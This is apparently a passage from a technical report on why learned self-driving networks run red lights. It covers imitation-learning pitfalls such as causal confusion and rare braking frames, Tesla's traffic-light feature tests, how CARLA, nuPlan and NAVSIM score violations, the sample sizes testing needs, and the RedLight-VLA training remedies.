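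The end-to-end systems worked from simulated camera images, and most also used lidar. A car that crossed on red may have misread the light, so the comparison with the modular systems is not entirely fair. But the end-to-end systems also had wider problems with right of way. None of the four ever waited safely at a yield sign, while three of the four modular systems did. The tests all took place in simulation, at bicycle speed, with research software much older and smaller than anything now on sale. They show that a network can drive plausibly in traffic without having learned to stop for red, but not how common the fault is in commercial cars.

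### Moving off while the light is still red

Three of the research systems drove into the intersection from a standstill at a red light, as the cars in some of NHTSA's complaints did. Unlike the research systems, the Florida car had stopped by itself and waited for 45 seconds. Its software must have treated the situation as a reason to stop, and the possible causes differ in what later changed its output.

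An automated car can run a red light when it assigns the wrong signal to its lane and obeys the green light for the next lane. In this case, the planner makes no mistake.

Human drivers often notice a green light because the car beside them moves. A network trained on their driving may learn the same cue and run a red light by following a neighboring car that has a green arrow. Stopping cross traffic is a similar cue, since it often means the car's own light will turn green next. But at an intersection with separate turning phases, other traffic may get a green first.

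The signal that applies to the car may show a red light with a green right-turn arrow, and the software misclassifies the arrow as a round green light.

**Confusion with a right turn on red.** In most of the United States, a driver may turn right on red after a full stop if the way is clear. If a car applied this rule when going straight or turning left, it would stop, then drive through the red light at the next gap in traffic.

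Drivers stop at stop signs and then go, and they leave red lights after fairly typical waits. A network may learn the habit of resuming after a pause better than the reason for the pause because of how developers train it.

Most of these causes look alike from the driver's seat. They differ in what happened just before the car left, in the signal state that the software had recorded, and in how the car would respond to an altered recording of the scene:

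| Cause | What happens just before the car leaves | Recorded state of its own light | Change that should keep the car in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green for the next lane | The neighboring signal turns green | Green | Darken the neighboring signal |
| Neighboring car starts | A car alongside moves | Red | Remove that car |
| Misread arrow | An arrow lights up on the car's own signal | Green | Remove the arrow |
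| Right turn on red | A gap opens in cross traffic | Red | Fill the gap with another car |
| Habit of resuming | Nothing but the passage of time | Red | None: the car leaves even if the scene is frozen |

Altered recordings should work unusually well for these events. When engineers replay a recording of a moving car, any change in the software's steering or speed soon makes the recorded images wrong, because the car would have been somewhere else. A car waiting at a red light is stationary, so the images remain valid until it moves. The method also works for end-to-end networks that have no readable signal state, which would leave the third column of the table blank.

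Two of the causes, a green arrow for the next lane and a car starting to move in that lane, tend to occur together because the car starts a second or so after the arrow turns green. To separate them, investigators need cases in which the arrow turned green but the lane was empty, or in which a neighboring driver crept forward on red.

With enough events, timing alone can indicate whether an arrow is involved in the departures. At a signal with a 90-second cycle, a given arrow turns green once per cycle, so the chance that it turns green in the two seconds before an unrelated departure is about 2%. Among 20 departures, coincidence would account for fewer than one on average. If the arrow had just turned green in 15 of them, it would almost certainly be involved. A single event is much weaker evidence, especially if the investigators look for several cues and pick the one that occurred.

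The two complaints about Model Ys make some explanations less likely. In March 2025 the car was waiting to turn left, and it forced cross traffic to brake hard. If that traffic had a green light, the signals for going straight and turning left on the car's own approach must all have been red, since signal controllers are built to prevent conflicting greens. The neighboring lane could have had a green right arrow at most. The car may still have responded to a light for another approach or a more distant intersection, or followed a learned habit. There was no cross traffic in the Florida case, so a green light for the next lane could explain it. A habit copied from stop signs fits that case less well, because drivers do not usually wait 45 seconds at a stop sign when nobody is coming, though they often wait that long at a red light. Both arguments rely on the owners' accounts, and a record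 of the signals could show that either is wrong.

### A system that waits for the driver

A designer can avoid most of these errors by not letting the car start moving again on its own. Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, an Autopilot feature separate from FSD, takes this approach. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how the feature behaved on public roads.

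The researchers drove a Tesla Model Y repeatedly through selected intersections in and around Madison, Wisconsin, on roads with speed limits of 25 to 50 mph. They drove at night, to avoid disturbing other traffic, and only on roads with clear markings. GPS receivers logged the car's position and speed ten times a second, and a camera behind the windshield filmed the road ahead. The researchers matched the video to the GPS data and marked by hand when the light changed, when the car stopped and when the driver gave permission to proceed. For some tests, a Subaru drove ahead of the Tesla.

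The dataset sorts what the car did into stopping, accelerating and following:

- **Stopping.** At a red or yellow light, the car shows a red line on its screen, slows down and stops at that line. It does the same at a stop sign. With no vehicle ahead, it also slows for a green light and stops there unless the driver intervenes.
- **Accelerating.** The driver gives permission with a light press on the accelerator. The car then speeds up, whether it has already stopped or is still slowing down.
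- **Following.** If the car detects a vehicle ahead, it follows it straight through a green light without slowing or asking for permission.

After a red light turns green, a car at the front of the queue waits for the driver in the same way. A green arrow in the next lane or a learned habit of moving off should not be enough to send it into the intersection, because the driver must also press the pedal. However, the car makes a false stop at every green light where the driver does nothing, which would be intolerable in a car without a driver. The researchers describe no case of the car entering on red, but they recorded only 13 approaches to red or yellow lights, far too few to reveal a rare error.

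They also fitted a standard car-following model to the recordings, treating the stop line as a parked car. In the fitted model, the car corrects its speed about eight times as strongly when it stops as when it accelerates. This is consistent with a system that brakes early and pulls away gently, although the model's speeds while stopping were off by 1.7 m/s on average.

Whether the car stops at a green light thus depends on whether it detects a vehicle in front. To find how close that vehicle must be, Li and colleagues had the Subaru drive toward a green light at a steady speed. They set the Tesla to 40 mph and switched the feature on at different distances behind the Subaru. At about 40 and 60 m, the Tesla followed the Subaru through. At about 90 and 150 m, it slowed down and stopped at the line. Li and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 90 m, but the trials only place it between about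 60 and 90 m, and the driver could not control the distance precisely.

At such distances, the vehicle ahead is a poor guide to whether the light will still be green. At 40 mph, a car 60 m behind another reaches the same point about 3.4 seconds later. If the first car crosses the line just as the green ends, a 3-second yellow will have turned red before the second car arrives. The feature therefore has to keep checking the light while it follows the car in front, and be ready to stop following it when the light changes.

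## Why learning from human driving teaches red lights poorly

A network trained by imitation learning has to infer the rule about red lights from recordings of people driving. Although people stop at most red lights, the recordings contain few moments when the light determines what the driver does. Other things in the scene also predict a stop almost as well as the light does, and a recorded path never shows why the driver stopped.

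Recorded drivers also run red lights, and a network may copy them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in an early experiment described below, networks still crossed on red after training on the driving of a program that always obeyed the signals.

### A rare decision in an averaged loss

Imitation learning averages the network's error over all recorded frames, and most frames show steady driving in a lane, where almost any sensible path is nearly right. Only about 1.5% of frames in the recordings that Sudhakar and colleagues used show hard braking.

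Suppose a network's path is off by 0.1 m in ordinary frames and by 5 m in the 1.5% of frames that involve braking. Halving the ordinary error would lower the average loss by 0.985 × 0.05 = 0.049 m, while halving the braking error would lower it by only 0.015 × 2.5 = 0.038 m. Training therefore favors an improvement in lane keeping that no passenger would notice over one that could decide whether the car stops before the line.

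The large errors may count for even less than this suggests. Training adjusts the weights according to how much each change would reduce the loss. If the loss is plain distance, reducing an error by 1 cm lowers the loss by the same amount whether the error is 10 cm or 5 m, so the braking frames, which are 1.5% of the total, have roughly 1.5% of the influence on the weights. If the distances are squared, the braking frames dominate instead, adding 0.375 to the loss while the ordinary ones add about 0.01.

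But squaring the error creates a different problem at the stop line. Suppose the network can't distinguish between a set of recorded scenes, and the driver stayed put in 70% of them and moved 10 m forward in the other 30%. Moving 3 m forward minimizes the average squared error, even though no driver did that and it puts the car over the line.

Training on plain distance avoids the compromise, because the best prediction is then whatever most drivers did. But it makes the car go as soon as "go" is slightly more likely than "stay", since both mistakes count as the same 10 m error. If running a red light is a hundred times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should go only when it is about 99% sure that it is allowed to. The recordings don't contain that ratio. Many newer networks avoid the compromise by proposing several paths and then choosing one, but if they are trained to choose only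 by matching the driver, the two mistakes still count equally.

Red lights are common in recordings of human driving. At ten frames a second, a 45-second wait produces 450 frames with a red light in view. In nearly all of them the car is stopped and should stay stopped, which a network can predict from the car's speed alone. The light matters mostly in the second or so when the driver starts to brake and the second or so when it turns green. Recording more ordinary driving adds frames of every kind in the same proportions.

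### Cues that predict a stop without causing it

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described what happens when a network bases its actions on something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it. In their illustration, a camera films both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images learns to brake when the indicator is on. This works almost perfectly on the recordings. On the road the indicator stays dark, because the network is waiting for it before braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better with less information.

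The usual test, on recordings left out of training, does not reveal the fault. A human drove in those recordings too, so the indicator still predicts braking. It stops predicting braking only when the network itself is driving.

de Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but showed some of them the expert's previous action. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those that could see the previous action then needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better and played worse.

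The paper also reproduces another group's results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The results varied considerably between runs, but the difference was in the same direction as in the other games.

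At a red light, the misleading cues come from other road users. The signals cause the car ahead to brake, the next lane to fill up and cross traffic to start moving. These cues are harder to remove than a dashboard indicator, because a car does have to stop behind a stationary vehicle.

Suppose that in 85 of 100 recorded stops at red lights, a car was braking ahead or traffic was crossing, and in the other 15 the lamp was the only cue. A network that responds only to traffic gets the first 85 right. Only the other 15 can train it to respond to the lamp, and they make up about 0.2% of the data if all braking frames make up 1.5%. Traffic is also much easier to see. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a car 1.8 m wide is 180 pixels across at 20 m, while a lamp 100 m away is 6 pixels across. The resulting network would drive well in traffic but fail when it is first in line at a quiet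 intersection.

The car's own motion is a cue that is always present. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines networks that learn to repeat their previous action, which it calls the copycat problem. Drivers' actions change little from one tenth of a second to the next, so repeating the last action is an excellent prediction except when the action changes, such as when a driver starts to brake. A network that has learned this tends to keep a moving car moving as it approaches a red light.

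A model trained on human driving also tends to keep a stopped car stopped, which researchers call the inertia problem. The car still waits at a red light, but mostly because it is already stationary rather than because the light is red. If something sets it rolling, its motion makes it more likely to continue.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy based on experiment. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and keep the subset that performs best. In the simpler tasks this took tens of trials. But the method needs inputs that are separate variables, such as "lamp color" and "speed of the car ahead", and a camera image is not divided into such variables. They tested the method only on simple tasks.

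Seven years later, the problem is still unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or the expensive general remedy of repeatedly asking an expert what to do. It adds that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several attempts to solve the problem in driving, including randomly withholding the car's past motion during training.

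Some researchers reject causal confusion as the explanation and blame covariate shift, in which a network's small errors lead it into situations the recordings never covered. If they are right, the network needs examples of recovering from its own mistakes, whereas causal confusion calls for scenes in which the traffic doesn't match the light, such as a red light on an empty road. Letting the network drive in simulation and labeling the correct action at each moment could supply both.

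### Stops without reasons

A car that slows from 50 km/h to a standstill over 40 m follows much the same path whether the driver stopped for a red light, a stop sign, a pedestrian or a passenger who wanted to get out. The training target is a list of positions and does not record why the driver stopped. *CausalDrive* (2026) points out that such a path also mixes where the driver wanted to go with how the driver reacted to others, so the network has to infer both from a single target.

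At an intersection, the path also doesn't show which light applied to the driver or which line the driver was stopping for. American intersections often have eight or nine lights in view. A driver's stop fits the rule "stop if the light for my lane is red", but it also fits "stop if the largest light is red" and "stop if most of the lights are red". These rules agree wherever all the lights facing the car show the same color. They can conflict when a turn lane has its own arrow, and only recordings of those moments can teach the network which rule is right. The recordings therefore help least with signal assignment, which is already the hardest part of reading a traffic light.

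The recordings also don't show the consequences of running a red light, because the careful drivers in them stop and nothing happens. An instructor tells a human learner that crossing on red can kill someone, but in the network's training it is only a path that ends some meters too far forward.

### Early experiments

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well networks learned to obey red lights by imitation. They trained the networks to imitate a program that drove in the Carla simulator, had access to the exact state of the simulated town and obeyed the traffic rules. They then tested the networks on roads with no other cars or pedestrians, in the same town and in a second town with different weather. The table gives the share of traffic lights that each network crossed on red.

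| Network | Training town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| CIL, trained on older data without stops at red lights | 83% | 82% |
| Small network, trained on data with stops | 71% | 81% |
| CILRS, a larger network, 10 hours of driving | 47% | 64% |
| CILRS, 100 hours of driving | 27% | 78% |

CIL's training data included no examples of drivers stopping for red lights, so its scores show roughly how a car performs if it ignores the lights. Compared with CIL, the 100-hour network had learned a lot about the lights in the town where it was trained, but almost none of this carried over to another town. Ten times as much data improved its compliance in the training town but worsened it elsewhere. Codevilla and colleagues attribute such losses to the variety of recordings growing more slowly than their length, and all of the recordings used here came from one small town.

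The 100-hour network, which crossed most of its lights on red, also ran out of time on 42% of the empty routes in the new town and weather, against 4% for the 10-hour network. Both faults make sense if its stopping depended heavily on something other than the lamp, such as its own speed. The group found that failures from inertia became more common with more training data. Training the network to also estimate its speed from the image reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

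Low image resolution is another possible explanation. The researchers shrank the images to 200 by 88 pixels. If the camera's view was 90 degrees wide, a 30 cm lamp 20 m away covered only one or two pixels. The 100-hour network must have learned some visual cue from the lights in its own town to reach 27%, but that cue may have been too faint to recognize among different buildings. Results also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so small differences in the table mean little.

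A follow-up, *SAM* (2019), supplied some of the missing reasons. For each frame, the simulator provided a map of what each pixel showed and three "stop intentions", numbers between 0 and 1 that indicated how urgently the car had to brake for a vehicle, a pedestrian or a red light. The researchers first trained one network to drive from this information without any camera image. They then trained a second network to drive from the camera alone while reproducing the first network's internal values, so the extra information was needed only during training.

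The *SAM* network crossed 87% of the lights on green, averaged over both towns and all weather, compared with 42% for CILRS. In the hardest setting, the new town with new weather, the figures were 73% and 35%, so even with perfect labels from a simulator, *SAM* still crossed more than a quarter of the lights on red. The improvement over CILRS is good evidence that the recorded path left out something the network needed. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the stop intentions, because *SAM* also learned from the pixel maps and had a different design. The separate tests of each ingredient measured how often the car reached its destination, not how it behaved at lights.

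### The same weaknesses in larger models

Networks have grown much larger since 2019, and the newest ones build on models already trained on huge collections of images and text, but high scores can still hide basic weaknesses. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on turns. When the models only had to plan a turn from recorded scenes, four of them succeeded 86% to 95% of the time. Those scenes start at or near a position that a human driver had reached, so a network's own errors never build up. When the same four drove by themselves in simulators reconstructed from real recordings, they passed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator. The test did not count running a red light as a failure, so it does not show how well the models obey signals.

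*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested LEAD and SimLingo, two models with high scores on a standard benchmark, on 100 simulated routes with roadworks and pedestrians, and recorded when they ran red lights. In clear daylight, LEAD ran a red light on three of 34 routes and SimLingo on four. In fog at dusk neither did, and on stormy nights only SimLingo did, on two of 33 routes. The researchers infer that the models have trouble deciding when a visible signal requires a stop, since poor visibility would have caused more violations in fog and storms than in daylight.

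That inference is plausible but is based on nine routes. The 100 routes seem to have been split among the three kinds of weather, so the daylight routes may simply have had more traffic lights. A lit lamp also stands out better against a dark sky than a bright one, so clear daylight is not necessarily the easiest condition for reading it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that drives from a single front camera responds to the traffic light itself. They used an image editor to turn green lights red in 193 recorded scenes, and kept the car's past motion and route the same. In the example they show, the planned path changes from driving on to a full stop. So imitation can teach a network to respond to a traffic light, at least some of the time. But one example doesn't show how often, and they also report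 visible edits that hardly changed the path.

They also measured how much the image, the route and the car's past motion affect the network's internal values. They ran 9,000 images through the network, each with three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, the route for 26.1% and past motion for 24.0%. Combinations that involved the image accounted for another 18.5%. These shares depend on the inputs chosen, and comparing a stopped car with a moving one is bound to make motion look important. Still, they are consistent with a network that relies heavily on how the car has been moving.

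Another of their examples is more worrying. The car was in a turn lane at a red light, and one of the network's 50 candidate paths was to stay where it was. The network ranked that path below a dangerous one and selected the dangerous one, which accelerated into the intersection. With an added component that corrected the candidates' scores, it selected the path that stayed put.

Some models are trained to write out the reasons that recorded stops lack, with sentences such as "stop for the red light", but their driving may depend only weakly on what they write. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the stated reasons of four models, for instance changing a decision to stop into one to go, and measured how far the planned path moved. Even in the most responsive model, Alpamayo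 1.5, rewriting the reasons moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did. Its text specified steering left or right in 155 scenes, and its path went the stated way in 71 of them, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

The experiment did not test traffic lights separately, and a path that follows the cameras instead of the text can still be correct. But a sentence about a red light evidently need not control what the car does. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a related finding that models' accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with the accuracy of their paths.

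### Is red-light running a distinct kind of failure?

Rare events, misleading cues and missing reasons affect everything a network learns by imitation. Red lights merit separate treatment because they lack the usual safeguards against small errors.

When a car drifts toward the edge of its lane, each new image shows the error while it is still small enough to correct. In simulation, small corrections were enough even for most of one model's failed turns. When Gao and colleagues rotated the model's plans to cancel its heading error, usually by about a degree or less, seven of the ten failed turns finished without incident.

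A car gets no such correction at a red light. It must either stop at the line or drive through, and it has to decide from a few pixels showing a light that may be 100 m away. If the network puts the chance of green at 51% instead of 49%, its action can change from a complete stop to driving through at full speed. The road ahead is clear in both cases, so the collision-avoidance system has nothing to react to until cross traffic appears.

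A car that brakes only when it sees cross traffic may brake too late. Suppose two cars approach an intersection at right angles, both at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and emergency braking of 8 m/s², each needs about 16 m to stop. When they are 16 m from the point where their paths cross, a building whose corner stands 7 m from each path still hides them from each other. If there is no cross traffic, even perfect collision avoidance won't keep a car from running the red light.

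The rule is all or nothing only at the stop line, which weakens part of this argument. On the approach, the car has several seconds to check the light again and brake gradually, so a brief misreading may not matter. The car runs the light only if the error lasts or occurs at the last moment.

Obstacles are also a less reliable safeguard than the argument requires. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested how driving models respond to pedestrians by editing recorded scenes. When a pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance, and the median change in the planned distance was at most 8 cm for every model. The test examined plans without letting the models drive on, and a real car may have a separate emergency braking system. But the learned policy itself may miss a person in the road nearly as easily as a traffic light.

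The main objection is that red lights are not alone. Other violations have most of the same features:

| Situation | What the car has to notice | What blocks the way | Does the correct action change from minute to minute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | A small lamp | Nothing until cross traffic arrives | Yes |
| Stop sign | A small sign | Nothing until cross traffic arrives | No |
| Entering a road the wrong way | Signs and lane markings | Nothing until oncoming traffic arrives | Rarely |
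| Rail crossing | Flashing lights, sometimes a gate | The gate, if there is one, or the train | Yes |
| Following too closely (for comparison) | A large vehicle | That vehicle | Continuously |

On this view, running red lights is only the best-known example of a broader problem, in which cars break rules when no obstacle forces them to comply. The record supports this. NHTSA's opening file on FSD contained as many complaints about opposing lanes and wrong-way turns as about red lights, and the end-to-end systems that Li and colleagues tested also failed at yield signs.

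The *SAM* experiments also suggest that a network can learn to reach its destination without learning to obey all the traffic rules. CILRS completed 60% of its routes on a benchmark that did not penalize running red lights or driving into the opposite lane or onto the sidewalk. When the researchers counted any of these as a failure, it completed 6%.

The objection is right about the broad category, but red lights and rail crossings differ from the rest because the correct action at the same place changes. A stop sign means the same thing every day, so a network can learn to stop from the look of the place, and a map can store the rule permanently. At a traffic light, a car may have to stop one minute and go the next, and the two camera images may differ by only a few pixels. The car therefore cannot determine what to do from familiarity with the intersection or even a perfect map.

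This affects which remedies are likely to work. *DriveZero* taught its network to respond to the light's changing color by adding a reward for obeying it. There is no obvious reason why that should also stop the car from turning the wrong way into a one-way street. If it did, that would suggest the network had learned something more general about rules; otherwise, developers would have to find and teach the other rules one by one.

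## Training for red-light compliance and measuring it

To tell whether a remedy works, a developer needs a measurement that changes with how often a car runs red lights. The most common scores in driving research barely change with that frequency, and several leave red lights out altogether.

### What displacement error misses

Displacement error is the average distance between the path a network plans and the path the human drove. Suppose a driver stops at a red light, 1 m behind the stop line. One network's five-second plan matches the driver's path for three seconds, then drifts steadily ahead and ends 2 m farther on, with the car 1 m over the line. Another network's plan also matches for three seconds, then falls steadily behind and ends 5 m short of the driver's position. The average errors are 0.4 m and 1.0 m, so the network that crossed the line on red gets the better score.

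Averaging over many recordings can hide a complete failure to brake. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s² and the network plans to continue at a steady speed, the two paths are 13.5 m apart after three seconds, and 4.5 m apart on average over that time. A network that did this in one frame out of 200 would raise its average error by only about 0.02 m, and researchers regularly report improvements of that size.

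An alternative is to check whether the path crosses the stop line while the light is red. Not all benchmarks do this, and those that do penalize violations by different amounts.

### How the main benchmarks count a red light

| Benchmark | Effect of a red-light violation on the score |
|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | Multiplies the route's score by 0.70 each time |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | Multiplies it by 0.71 the first time; later violations cost less |
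| NoCrash | None |
| Traffic-school | The whole route counts as a failure |
| nuPlan | None |
| NAVSIM v1 | None |
| NAVSIM v2 | Reduces the scene's score to zero, unless the recorded human also ran the light |

#### CARLA and NoCrash

CARLA, the simulator used in the early imitation experiments, has a public leaderboard for driving systems. A route's driving score is *R* × *P*, where *R* is the percentage of the route completed and *P* is a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the factor as *P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ), where *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c*ⱼ is its coefficient. Running a red light has a coefficient of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for a stop sign, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian.

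CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the previous version, multiplied the score by 0.70 for each red light a car ran. Entrants worked out that they could score higher by ending a route early, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. Suppose a car runs one red light in every tenth of a route. Under the old formula, it scored 10.3 if it stopped after 30% of the route and 2.8 if it finished. Under the new one, it scores 13.6 if it stops there and 20 if it finishes. The drawback is that each further violation now lowers the score by less. On a completed route, the first red light takes off 28.6 points and the tenth takes off 1.7.

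A driving score also mixes compliance with progress. A car that finishes its route but runs two red lights scores 56, while one that obeys every light but stops permanently halfway along its route scores 50. The leaderboard separately reports infractions per kilometer, which is more informative, though a car has more chances to run a red light on a route with more traffic lights. According to Li and colleagues, even the full set of results can miss hazards that critical configuration tests find.

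Even the best scores are well below perfect. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested planners on 36 CARLA routes using the older scoring method. Their learned policy scored 64 and a rule-based planner scored 73, even though both received the exact state of the simulated world instead of camera images.

NoCrash, an older CARLA benchmark, counts a route as a success if the car arrives in time without a crash, even if it runs red lights. Codevilla and colleagues therefore created a separate test for traffic lights. *SAM* introduced a stricter standard, Traffic-school, which also counts red-light and lane violations as failures. The success rate of *SAM*'s own network fell from 72% to 47% under this standard.

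The drop was steepest on empty roads. In the new town with new weather, *SAM*'s success rate fell from 83% to 15% without traffic and from 68% to 25% in regular traffic, so under the stricter rules the network did better with other cars around. Lane violations also contribute to these figures, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network stops at red lights partly because other cars do.

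#### nuPlan

nuPlan tests planners in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Its first description, *NuPlan* (2021), listed metrics under the heading of traffic rule violations, but they covered collisions, leaving the road and the distance kept from other vehicles. The current closed-loop score, for which the planner drives the simulated car, still omits red lights. It includes collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel, progress, speed limits and comfort.

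The collision rule may not penalize a car that runs a red light either. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan penalizes a collision only if the tested car could be responsible, such as when it hits a stopped vehicle, a vehicle in front, or one in the next lane during a lane change. If cross traffic hits the side of a car that ran a red light, the collision doesn't clearly fit any of these examples. nuPlan's open-loop score, which compares a plan with the recording without letting the planner drive, accepts an average distance error of up to 8 m.

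*DriveZero* reports some of the highest closed-loop scores so far. Its planner, DriveRL, scores 95.2 out of 100 on the main set of scenarios, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Replaying the human driver's path scores 93.5. By this measure the software drives better than the person did, but the score does not penalize running a red light in itself.

#### NAVSIM

NAVSIM scores a four-second plan. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the software simulates how a car would follow the plan and checks the result ten times per simulated second. Version 1 multiplies a weighted average of progress, safe distances and comfort by factors for collisions and for staying on the road. Version 2 adds factors for direction of travel and for traffic lights:

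score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

NC stands for no at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, DDC for driving-direction compliance and TLC for traffic-light compliance. The bracket contains progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). *WA-JEPA* (2026) defines TLC as 0 if the car crosses a stop line on red and 1 otherwise, so one violation reduces the plan's whole score to 0.

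*DriveWLA* (2026) describes an exception in which the benchmark sets a factor to one for the planner if the recorded human scores zero on it. This avoids penalizing a planner for an error in the map or the labels, but it also means that a planner isn't penalized for copying a real violation.

The highest NAVSIM v2 scores have more than doubled, but traffic-light compliance has hardly changed. *DriveZero* compiled these results in September 2026 for a difficult set of scenes. The test's first stage starts from recorded scenes, and its second from synthetic ones in which the car has strayed from the human driver's path.

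| Planner | Overall score | TLC, first stage | TLC, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, an older camera network | 25.1 | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| DriveZero | 51.5 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| SimScale | 53.2 | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| PDM-Closed, which receives the exact state of the scene | 56.6 | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| DriveZero with extra simulated training data | 57.1 | 99.3% | 98.4% |

The 98.4% compliance figure is an average over all scenes, including those with no red light to run. If one scene in ten had a red light the car could run, violations in 1.6% of all scenes would mean that the car ran 16% of those lights. The four-second window can also miss some violations. If a car waits 45 seconds at a red light and then sets off while it is still red, this counts as a violation only if the scene happens to include the moment the car leaves.

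Version 2 scores from different papers may not be comparable. Researchers have corrected the program that computes the score, and some report it on the difficult scenes and others on the ordinary version 1 scenes.

### How many red lights a test needs

The differences in the first-stage column are smaller than they look. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test set has 450 scenes. If the first stage uses all of them, a score of 99.8% means one violation and 99.3% means three, a difference that could easily be chance.

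A car that commits no violations in a test may still sometimes run red lights. If it runs each red light with probability *p*, and the approaches are independent, the probability of no violations in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* approaches without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*.

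To show with 95% confidence that a car runs fewer than one red light in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 approaches without a violation, or about 474,000 with one violation. The Madison tests of Tesla's traffic-light feature included 13 approaches to red or yellow lights, too few to rule out a violation rate of about 21%.

One in 100,000 is a reasonable target, because a million cars that each met ten red lights a day would still run 100 of them daily. At that pace, a single car would take 82 years to complete the test, so a university research group could not complete it. A fleet of 1,000 cars could finish in a month, but the company would have to keep the software unchanged during that time and count the cases in which a human braked just before the line.

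The calculation also assumes that the approaches are independent, but repeated approaches to the same intersection are not. If some feature of a site triggers the error, as the incidents in Joppa suggest, repeatedly driving past harmless sites reveals little about other sites. If one intersection in 1,000 has the dangerous feature, a test at 300 randomly chosen intersections has a 74% chance of including no intersection with that feature, however many times the car approaches each one. Testers therefore need many different intersections as well as many red lights.

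### RedLight-VLA: extra weight and extra labels

Imitation teaches red lights poorly, partly because braking is rare in the recordings and because a recorded path doesn't show why the driver stopped. In August 2026, Sudhakar and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. They started with a vision-language-action model, a driving network built around a language model. It predicts the next five seconds of driving from a route, the car's recent motion and five front-camera images covering half a second.

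#### Reweighting

The first remedy makes rare maneuvers count for more in training. A program calculates the human driver's speed and acceleration from the recorded path. It gives a frame extra weight if the driver is about to do any of the following:

- brake harder than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, or harder than 3 m/s² at any moment
- lose more than 30% of the car's current speed
- pull away from a standstill
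- accelerate harder than 2.5 m/s², or gain more than 2 m/s

Rarer maneuvers get larger weights, up to a limit of 15. The program then rescales the weights so they average one, because otherwise the total loss would grow and training would take larger steps than intended. If hard-braking frames make up 1.5% of the data and each gets the maximum weight, their share of the total weight rises to about 19%.

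This calculation does not use the traffic light, so braking for a pedestrian counts as much as braking for a red light. A frame in which the car is waiting at a red light and will stay there gets no extra weight, and after rescaling it counts for slightly less than before. Reweighting therefore helps teach a network to slow down and pull away, but not to stay stopped, which is what the Florida car failed to do.

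#### Added tokens

The second remedy supplies the missing reason. Language models process their input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. Sudhakar and colleagues added three blank tokens to this sequence, one for the traffic light and two for the stop line. The model fills them in as it combines the camera images with the other inputs. During training, a small additional network uses the filled tokens to predict whether a light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the stop line is. Wrong predictions add to the loss, so the model learns to store that information in the tokens.

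The part of the model that produces the path can also use the tokens, which connects them to the driving more closely than a separate branch that only draws a light on the driver's screen. But the model isn't forced to base the path on them. The predictions matched the car's perception system on the presence of a light 95% of the time and on its color 94% of the time. The average error in the distance to the stop line was about 2.5 m, which is enough to put a car over the line.

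Zhang and colleagues also trained existing planners to locate traffic lights and signs as an additional task, and reported better scores for several kinds of planner. A traffic light covers so little of the image that the background can dominate the training signal, so they gave the task its own output and a loss that emphasizes difficult examples. But their scores don't measure red-light violations separately.

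#### Results

Sudhakar and colleagues trained four versions of their model on the same data. In an overshoot, the planned path crosses the stop line on red where the human driver stayed behind it. In a false stop, the planned speed falls below 1 m/s at a green light where the human driver drove on.

| Version | Overshoot on red | False stops on green | Speed error at the stop line | Displacement error near signals | Displacement error elsewhere |
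|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 m/s | 0.274 m | 0.268 m |
| Reweighting only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.264 m | 0.259 m |
| Added tokens only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.77 m/s | 0.255 m | 0.252 m |
| Both | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 m/s | 0.247 m | 0.241 m |

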